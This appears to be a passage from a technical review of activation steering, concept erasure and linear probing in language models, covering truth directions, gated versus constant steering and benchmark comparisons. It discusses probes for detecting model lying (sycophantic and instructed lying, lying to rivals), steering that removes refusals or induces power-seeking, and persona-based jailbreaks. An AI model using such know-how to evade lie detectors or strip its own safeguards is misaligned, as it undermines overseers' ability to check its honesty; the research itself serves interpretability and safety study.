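Erasing a concept over a whole dataset can also leave it linearly readable within each context. Suppose 80% of toxic comments and 20% of non-toxic ones are informal, and one coordinate is 1 for informal comments and 0 for formal ones. The coordinate then averages 0.8 for toxic comments and 0.2 for non-toxic ones. An eraser that equalizes these averages by shifting all toxic comments by the same amount must lower their coordinate by 0.6, which puts them 0.6 below non-toxic comments of the same style. A linear classifier could then detect toxicity among formal comments, even though this coordinate was 0 for all of them before erasure.

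*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a concept is associated with another label, no representation can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each group of examples that share a label while keeping the label linearly readable. In tests on four image models, concepts remained detectable within these groups after LEACE. The theorem does not depend on the type of data, so it also applies to language models, where a probe that fails on a mixed set of prompts does not show that erasure worked in each context.

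Later layers can make an erased concept readable again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a physical quantity after the first block of a model trained on astronomical data. A probe's R² fell from 0.90 to about 0, then returned to 0.91 after the next attention step. This measurement does not show whether the model recomputed the same representation or formed a new one.

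### Always-on and triggered ablation

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) compared ablation with and without a check on the whole input. They aimed to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in Gemma 2 2B while preserving the model's other abilities.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. It selects features that are much more active on hazardous text than on Wikipedia text. For each input, it then computes the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If that share exceeds the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text, the method sets the selected features to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing.

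The always-on alternative, by Farrell and colleagues, suppresses a feature at every token where the feature is active, with no such check. The table also includes RMU, which changes the model's weights. For each method, the table shows the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping general accuracy at 99% or more.

| Method | Hazardous biology questions | General questions | Conversation score |
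|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.36 |
| Always-on suppression | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Triggered suppression | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The original model scores 100% because the test includes only questions it answered correctly in every ordering of the four options. Guessing would score 25%. On the 305 general questions, the side effects of the two suppression methods differ by about one question, so the trigger's advantage is that it allows much stronger suppression for about the same damage.

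The trigger accounts for only part of the improvement, because the two methods also select features differently. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that better selection alone lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions by about 8 points. When they used their own feature selection for both forms of suppression, both removed the hazardous knowledge, but strong always-on suppression lowered general accuracy, while the triggered version kept it above 99%.

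The always-on method acts only where a feature is active, so it is not a constant intervention. In effect, the experiment compares a gate based on one token with a gate based on the whole input. The whole-input gate can stay off when a biological term appears once in a history question. It also makes errors, since its threshold is set so that about 5% of the Wikipedia passages exceed it. Raising the threshold reduces the side effects but lets more hazardous questions through.

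### Edits that use an abnormal pathway

An edit can change a model's output without acting on anything the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Since the second is always zero, only the third contributes to the output, although changing the second would change it too.

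Copying the component along the direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the activations and raises the output from 0 to 1. Copying the third neuron's activation would have the same effect on the output, although v̂ does not involve that neuron. The change along v̂ depends on information from the first neuron but affects the output through the second, which is normally inactive.

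Directional ablation can mislead in the same way, by making a direction appear necessary when it is not. With x = 1, removing v̂ turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Setting the first two neurons to zero, however, leaves the output at 1, so the network does not need them. Makelov and colleagues suggest a related check for edits that copy a component between runs. It involves removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and seeing whether the rest still works.

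Wu and colleagues dispute that such edits are necessarily illusions. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they reply that a direction the model really uses may include a part that later layers ignore. For example, an earlier layer might write a concept along (1, 1) when later layers read only the second coordinate. Finding an ignored part is therefore no reason to reject the direction.

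Sutter and colleagues accept that point and shift the objection to directions that combine two unrelated functions. They prove that if one direction separates inputs into groups by some property, another controls an output, and the groups are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can link the two. In a Pythia model, they linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

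Their second example is more plausible. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent carrying a one in addition. Editing it changed the tens digit as expected, but removing it entirely lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as removing random subspaces did. They caution that self-repair could also explain such a small drop. Their stronger evidence is that the direction separating the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

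Training a direction to have a large effect makes this kind of error more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied activations between film reviews in a small Qwen model. Copying only the part along one learned direction, just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire activation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2, which normally offsets part of the direction's effect. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess.

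A difference in means is less prone to this problem because researchers don't choose it for the size of its effect, though searching over layers and strengths for the largest change in behaviour brings back some of the risk. An edit that relies on an abnormal pathway can still be useful for control, but its success is poor evidence of how the model represents the concept. The edit may also be less reliable in new contexts, because training put little pressure on later layers to respond consistently to a signal they rarely received.

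## Evidence from probing: does a direction keep its meaning?

Ablating a direction on film reviews shows only what the direction does in film reviews. Probing checks more directly whether the direction means the same thing elsewhere, because experimenters can train a probe on one kind of input and test it on another. Both kinds of intervention rely on a stable direction, whether to apply a constant vector along it or to compute a gate from it.

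Most of the evidence concerns truth, because statements are easy to label as true or false. The usual score is AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when a probe ranks every true statement above every false one. At 0, the probe still separates the two groups but ranks the false statements above the true ones.

### A probe that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". They gave Gemma each question with each answer already filled in and recorded the activation at the answer token, which shows how the model represents even the answer it would not give. To find the direction for factuality,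 they fitted a logistic regression on generic questions, mostly about basic science.

They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score. If the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A shift that affects both scores equally does not change the margin, but it would affect a gate with a fixed threshold. One of the conversations lowered the scores of both correct and wrong answers.

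In the first test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and then added two examples of wrong answers. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics reversed too. The probe may have learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, normally the correct one. To guard against this, they refitted the probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that a single direction had to mark correct answers in both.

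They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic facts roughly held, but the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, even with the refitted probe. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar way.

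| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had about the same effect as the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. Qwen 3 14B also showed a reversal on opposite day, but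 it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the other tests had no baseline.

Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model along a direction that predicted a "yes" answer from the token before the answer. With no conversation, this made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, its effect was similar before and after the conversation.

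The paper lists several limits. It covers few conversations and concepts, and does not identify the mechanism. Asking a question might itself change the role the model is playing. The probes read activations after the answer, so they cannot show that the direction helped produce it. The steering experiment does not show this either, because it used a different token position.

### Where truth directions transfer

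Other studies found directions that worked across topics and phrasings. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple factual statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also worked on compound statements, exam questions, trivia and questions about a supplied passage. On the trivia questions, 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. On the exam questions, the probe was almost unaffected when three of the five worked examples in the prompt were made wrong. Wrong examples alone may therefore not be enough to reverse a direction; the opposite-day prompt also told the model to invert its answers.

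Transfer to negated statements was harder. Probes trained on positive statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

Whether a truth direction keeps its meaning also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" gave almost all negated statements the wrong label in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. In early layers, the strongest truth-related direction reverses when the statement contains "not". By layer 12, a direction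 that does not reverse explains as much of the variation. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layers 12 and 13, which may be partway through this change.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement violates the user's expectation. The table compares some of the successes and failures.

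| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | City facts, including negated and joined ones | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| City facts | Negated city facts, layers 4 to 10 | About 0 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
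| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | 0.28 | Ying and colleagues |

A single probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets did well on each of them, so a common direction existed even where probes had failed to transfer from one dataset to another. Because this probe was trained on examples of each kind of lying, its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. Steering along the common direction also worked poorly, which is another example of the gap between detection and control.

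Some studies compare directions by angle instead of by transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the original when the prompt also asked whether the statement was correct. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without a relevant passage in four models. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in middle layers, but never parallel. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

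However, two probes can look almost perpendicular and still sort statements in the same way. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while a version that gives little weight to directions along which activations barely vary explained 98%.

### Role-play with little change in truth scores

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether giving a model a historical persona reverses a truth direction, with 15 personas in Llama 3.3 70B. The test claims were ones the persona would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that an aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model to speak as the persona raised these claims' scores by only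 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12.

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model broadly harmful, had a larger effect. It raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 and rotated the truth direction, so that the old and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Because this training changed the model's weights, the result does not show that context alone can rotate the direction that far.

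These results do not directly contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how close a false claim's score came to the scores of true statements. The margin score instead compares two answers to the same question, so it can reverse without either answer's score changing much. The persona prompts also had some effect. For all 15 personas, false claims that the persona would have accepted kept more of their truth score than other false claims did.

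### Stable relations between moving concepts

Relations among concepts may be more stable than the concepts' individual positions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied about 1,000 words in 23 base models. They placed each word in a neutral prompt and in prompts about aspects such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes, then measured how far and in which direction its activation moved.

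Each word moved differently, and the leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements. But the displacements also had a component in common. They typically lay about 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. A constant vector could therefore reproduce part of what a context does to a word. Concrete words varied less than abstract words in the direction they moved.

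The pattern of similarities between displacements was consistent across models. Hu and colleagues used the pattern in one model to predict how held-out words would move in another, and their predictions were much better than those made with shuffled similarities. However, this consistency between models does not show that one direction works in every context within a model.

A fixed intervention can fail even when the relations between concepts stay the same. If a context rotated every activation by 180 degrees about the origin, the distances and angles between concepts would not change, but a linear probe through the origin would reverse every answer. In the chakras conversation, the relations themselves changed, since claims about chakras switched sides while generic facts stayed in place.

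### Three readings of a flip

The clearest apparent evidence that a concept's direction can change with context comes from Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*. They computed the difference in mean activations between true and false statements separately under honest and lying instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in late layers. True and false statements remained separable throughout. The same happened to the direction separating left from right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

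But a fitted direction can turn without any underlying direction moving. Suppose each activation carries two signals along fixed, perpendicular directions of length 1. The direction u carries whether the statement is true, and o carries the answer that the model is about to give. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let g be the strength of the answer signal relative to the truth signal:

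honest prompt: h = tu + gto

lying prompt: h = tu − gto

The difference in means is 2(u + go) under the honest prompt and 2(u − go) under the lying one. Their cosine similarity is

(1 − g²)/(1 + g²)

As g grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the similarity falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8, even though u and o stay the same. The predictions of a probe along u + go would reverse under the lying prompt once g exceeded 1. Pooling data from the two prompts cancels the answer signal and recovers u.

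Yang and colleagues also copied activations from lying runs into honest ones. Copying the activations of a few attention heads changed both the answer and the rotation, while copying those of random heads had little effect on either. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, which the two-signal example would also predict.

A general shift in the truth direction cannot explain the chakras result, because the same probe still sorted generic facts correctly in the same conversation. The direction would have to shift for one topic but not for others.

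In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), a model reads that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, and its activation shifts when the question changes from Alice to Bob. Across three models, the shift kept its direction when the names were replaced, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.93, and reversed when the two facts swapped places, with a similarity of −0.82 to −0.93. The direction stood for the second fact mentioned, whichever person that fact was about, so anyone who had labelled it the "Bob" direction would wrongly conclude that it had flipped.

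*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the same mistake can arise with truth. In a game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot distinguish them. With a rival, they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer must add up to 1, and a score near 0 for truth means a score near 1 for the required answer.

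In a Gemma 2 9B model that lied to every rival, a probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 for truth on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have detected a copy of the bit retained from the prompt. Even so, the result shows that the truth was still readable in rival cases, where the first probe's output was reversed.

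Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day refit only partly guards against this confusion. Someone playing opposite day knows that the sun is larger than the Earth but says it isn't, while a character who preaches about chakras believes what it says. A probe that tracked what the current character believes would therefore pass the opposite-day test but still reverse in the chakras conversation, and it would swing back and forth in the argument between two speakers. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play.

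A direction might keep its meaning while new information changes the model's estimate of whether a claim is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how probe scores for a statement changed with the sentences before it. For example, the claim that the children are wet should score higher after the sentence "Four children are playing in some water". Relevant premises generally changed the scores, but irrelevant ones often did too. Moving a premise's activation along the truth direction also changed the conclusion's score, which suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences.

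The chakras conversation could work in the same way, with each turn treating the claims as established. A follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues offers some support. They added a turn in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. If the probe tracked only the current role, a full switch to the role of critic should have made the margin positive again, but a single turn may not have completed the switch.

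### What each reading implies

| Reading | For a constant vector | For a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The direction moved | It pushes the wrong way in the new context, which needs its own vector | It reads an outdated direction and needs refitting or a nonlinear rule |
| The direction tracked something else | It still changes that other thing, so its effect on truth varies; a better-chosen vector might work everywhere | It needs training examples in which truth and the other thing differ |
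| The assessment changed | It still pushes toward "true" and needs no correction | It shows what the model treats as true, so it misses false claims that the model has accepted |

An intervention that computes its direction from the input is needed only if the direction moved. If the direction tracked something else, better training examples may be enough. If the model's assessment changed, refitting the probe could make matters worse, because a probe trained to label as false the claims the model accepts would have to rely on some other feature, such as their topic. A gate meant to catch those claims would need information from outside the model.

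### Experiments that could tell them apart

Refitting a probe in each context does not reliably show whether a direction has kept its meaning. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally cases for each. The new probes' AUROCs for truth on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the direction. A single probe trained under a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same cases. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both had classified held-out ally cases perfectly. A gate that uses a refitted probe could therefore pass a test on held-out ally cases and still confuse true with false on rival cases.

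A fixed probe can do worse than a newly trained one. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on both allies and rivals to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, their scores fell as low as 0.282. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

A better experiment would use many role-play conversations in which the true answer, the answer required by the instructions and the current character's view sometimes differ. All three can't differ on a single yes/no question, but each pair can differ on some questions. Experimenters would train a probe for truth on some conversations and test it on others, including some on new topics. If the probe worked on those, the original direction had tracked something other than truth. If only probes trained within each conversation worked, it would be more likely that the truth direction had moved.

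Experimenters could test whether the model's assessment had changed by ending the role-play and then asking questions whose answers depend on the disputed claim. Sturgeon and colleagues asked such questions, but while the persona was still in place. If the original probe still scored the claim as true after the role-play and the model still reasoned from it, the assessment had probably changed. If the probe's score and the model's reasoning both returned to normal, the score had more likely reflected the role.

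Steering could then help determine whether the model's assessment of a claim changed or the direction moved. Experimenters would push the claim's activation along the original direction during the conversation and check whether the model relied on the claim more in later answers. The push should have its usual effect if the assessment changed, but a weak or reversed effect if the direction moved. The test should measure effects on true and false claims separately, because a push that merely favours "yes" could otherwise look like a change in what the model treats as true. Lampinen and colleagues' steering experiment leaves that possibility open.

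## Constant and gated steering compared on the same tasks

A gate may improve steering even if its probe is unreliable in some contexts. The cleanest test is to add the same vector to the same model with and without the gate.

### Refusals with and without a condition

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on the same 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had used to test the ungated refusal vector. The table shows the refusal rates for three of their seven models.

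| Model and prompts | Unsteered | Ungated vector | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmful | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B, harmless | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT, harmful | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 |
| OLMo SFT, harmless | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmful | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, harmless | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |

With CAST, models refused 7 to 15 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than with the ungated vector, but 84 to 94 points fewer harmless ones. CAST brought the small Qwen model's refusal rates close to those of Llama 2 Chat 13B, a safety-trained model that refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

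In both training and testing, the harmless prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful prompts covered the same 45 categories. This made the test easier for the gate, which could rely partly on differences in style between harmless and harmful prompts. A harder test would include harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

### Toxicity within a fixed budget

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested each method for reducing toxicity at a range of strengths. They reported the lowest toxicity each method reached while keeping perplexity on Wikipedia sentences within 5% of the unsteered model's and accuracy on MMLU within 3%. The table shows toxicity scores, in percent, for continuations of prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The fixed map is LinEAS, which rescales and shifts each coordinate.

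| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Difference in means | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| Fixed map | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| Fixed map with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |

Adding the DSAS gate to these two interventions and a third, ITI, lowered toxicity in every case, by 18% to 65% of the ungated score.

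The other gated methods did not always outperform ungated steering. Ungated difference-in-means steering did better than all three on Gemma, and better than MERA and AlphaSteer on the larger Qwen model. On the smaller Qwen model it did worse than all three, but the ungated fixed map did better than them. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gate, because MERA and AlphaSteer also use their own steering directions. Only the rows with and without DSAS compare the same intervention.

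At equal strength, the DSAS gate slightly weakens the steering, so toxicity is a little higher than without the gate. However, the gate lets the experimenter raise the strength further before reaching the limits on perplexity and MMLU.

The size of this advantage depends on the exact limits. On Gemma, the ungated difference-in-means vector raised perplexity from 14.81 to 15.52, almost the maximum allowed, while the gated version left it at 14.78. A looser limit on perplexity alone would therefore have helped mainly the ungated vector. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also plotted the results over the whole range of strengths, and the gate improved the trade-off there too. This makes the gate's advantage more certain than its exact size under one set of limits.

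### Adding a gate for each neuron

Fereidouni and colleagues used similar limits with newer models and different prompts. They also tested whether steering could remove a concept, such as clouds or babies, from a model's text. The table's toxicity columns show the percentage of continuations that were toxic. Its concept columns show how often the concept still appeared, as a percentage of its unsteered rate, averaged over seven concepts.

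| Method | Gemma 3 4B, toxicity | Qwen 3 1.7B, toxicity | Gemma 3 4B, concepts | Qwen 3 1.7B, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
| DSAS with fixed mask only | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.28 | 63.94 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

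GAPS improved on both token-level gates in all four columns. Some of the improvement came from a better vector rather than more conditioning, since the fixed mask alone lowered Gemma's toxicity with DSAS from 3.52% to 2.06%. In concept removal on Gemma, however, the fixed mask worsened the results, and the gain came from the input-dependent mask.

Fereidouni and colleagues report their results for ungated steering only as curves. At equal toxicity, both token-level gates gave lower perplexity than the ungated vector. On Qwen, however, all methods had similar MMLU scores over most of the toxicity range, so whether a gate appears to help depends partly on how one measures damage to the model.

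The gates also rank differently in the two studies. In the study that introduced DSAS, it beat CAST on all three models, by more than 10 percentage points on Gemma 2. In the study by Fereidouni and colleagues, DSAS and CAST were nearly tied on Gemma 3, and CAST did better on toxicity on Qwen 3. The studies used different models and prompts, and Fereidouni and colleagues used a different version of CAST, which they recompute at every token.

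### A constant vector that does less damage

Luo and colleagues protect a model's other abilities by modifying a constant vector rather than gating it. Their method, SKOP, adds a vector to the queries in each attention head. In the fifth of heads most at risk, it first removes the parts of the vector that would draw attention away from the tokens those heads rely on. The resulting vectors are the same for every input.

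The table compares SKOP with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour score averages a model's ratings, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. Capability is the average percentage score on four tests of instruction-following and reasoning. The last column shows each method's average rank over all eight measures, where lower is better.

| Method | Behaviour | Truthfulness | Capability | Average rank |
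|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 | – |
| Difference in means | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 | 5.44 |
| CAST | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 | 5.63 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 3.38 |
| Query vector | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 | 4.75 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 2.69 |

CAST ranked last of the eight steering methods, just behind the ordinary difference in means. It preserved much more capability than that vector but changed behaviour much less. With CAST, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 41.8%, from 75.2% without steering. A closed gate cannot lower a score, so CAST's gate must have opened on many of these problems. SKOP and SADI, a fixed map, both ranked higher overall without a gate.

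Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise its effect on the target behaviour, without limiting damage. This penalises methods whose damage rises quickly with strength. CAST or the ordinary vector might have ranked higher at a lower strength, and a fixed limit on damage could have changed the ranking.

DSAS, GAPS and SKOP each did best in the study that introduced them. CAST worked well in its developers' tests but barely reduced toxicity on Gemma 2 and came last in the SKOP study. AlphaSteer beat CAST in its developers' jailbreak tests but did worse than a constant vector on two of the three models in the DSAS study. Developers usually know best how to tune their own method, and they also choose the tasks, so comparisons by other groups are especially useful.

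### Benchmarks of other groups' gates

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured the change on every other kind of safety test. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score)/(1 − original score)

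Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore counts as 0.5. Side effects are the root mean square of the changes on the other tests, so improvements on those tests also count.

Siu and colleagues compared steering with no safeguard against damage to steering with each of two safeguards. The first was a filter that discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. The second replaced this filter with a CAST gate.

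| Target | Result with the gate |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | About as effective as steering with no safeguard, with side effects close to those of the filtered version |
| Reducing hallucination | Usually the most effective of the three, with slightly more side effects |
| Reducing bias | Worse, because the gate opened too often |

The gate did not remove all side effects even where it helped. When Siu and colleagues used it against one kind of hallucination in Llama, the model still became more biased and complied with more harmful requests.

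*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model mention a given concept while answering ordinary instructions. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model, with concept expression, relevance and fluency each scored from 0 to 2. RePS is a constant vector trained on preferences between responses. S-PSR is a trained vector with a gate that varies its strength from token to token. The last column shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

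| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| RePS, constant | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| S-PSR, gated at one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| A-PSR, gated at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |

In English, the constant vector beat the single-layer gated one on all three measures, but it kept less of its effect in other languages. A-PSR did much better than both, but it steers every layer, so its lead can't be attributed to the gate alone.

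Asking for the concept in the prompt was a strong alternative to steering. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did without also having more side effects, averaged over 11 measures. When Lee and colleagues tried to restrict a model to one topic, however, CAST beat a prompting baseline for most topics.

Other benchmarks leave out gating or measure different things. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests four steering methods, none of them conditional, on six models. *RealControlBench* (2026) follows steered agents over several turns, which matters because a method that works on the first response may fail later. It finds that gains on familiar reasoning problems do not consistently carry over to new ones.

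Most of the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Results for activation capping include models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but they mainly compare one cap with another. In one experiment, *The Assistant Axis* replaced the persona direction with the main direction of variation among the roles a model can play. The two directions were similar, but capping along the second was less effective against persona-based jailbreaks. Capabilities also fell more than in the main experiments, a difference the paper attributes to running the models with faster software. Its scores are therefore hard to compare with those from other studies.

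### Where the damage is measured

The toxicity budgets measure damage on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, where a good gate should be almost closed, so they provide little information about the quality of the text the model writes when the gate is open.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and gave it the start of a story about an old man in a forest. The ungated vector turned the continuation into a discussion of programming, while the gated vector left it an ordinary story. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated vector produced a nearly meaningless passage about text files. The steering had removed the bananas, but it had also damaged the text in a way that would not have shown up in Wikipedia perplexity or MMLU scores.

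Luo and colleagues measured both effects on the same answers. They steered Llama toward power-seeking while it solved 100 mathematics problems.

| Steering | Power-seeking, 1 to 4 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 75% |
| Query vector | 2.50 | 53% |
| SKOP | 2.43 | 70% |

SKOP steered almost as strongly as the original vector and did much less damage. Each answer had to be both correct and power-seeking, so a gate could have protected the answers only by steering them less.

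### Why a better trade-off says little about linearity

Even if the concept is perfectly linear, a gate can lower toxicity more than a constant vector under the same limit on damage to neutral text. Suppose each unit of strength lowers toxicity on toxic prompts by e and causes damage d on neutral text, and total damage can be at most B. A constant vector can then have a strength of at most B/d, which lowers toxicity by eB/d.

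Now add a gate that averages p on toxic prompts and q on neutral text. The strength can rise to B/(qd), and toxicity falls by

p × e × B/(qd) = (p/q) × (eB/d)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the gate doubles the reduction in toxicity. Steering effects level off at high strengths, so the actual gain would usually be smaller.

The calculation assumes that one direction works for every toxic prompt and that later layers always respond in the same way. Even under these assumptions, the gate helps because neutral text does not need steering. It would also help if the concept were nonlinear, as long as the vector had some useful effect on toxic prompts. A better trade-off is therefore evidence against steering every input, but it does not show whether the concept has a single direction. DSAS's success suggests that a linear probe can detect toxicity well enough to be useful, which mildly supports linearity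 in detection.

If the damage occurs on the same prompts as the desired effect, p and q are equal and the gate loses its advantage. The concept test by Yang and colleagues is close to this case, since every instruction called for the concept. A gate can then help only by choosing better tokens or by pushing harder on some prompts than others.

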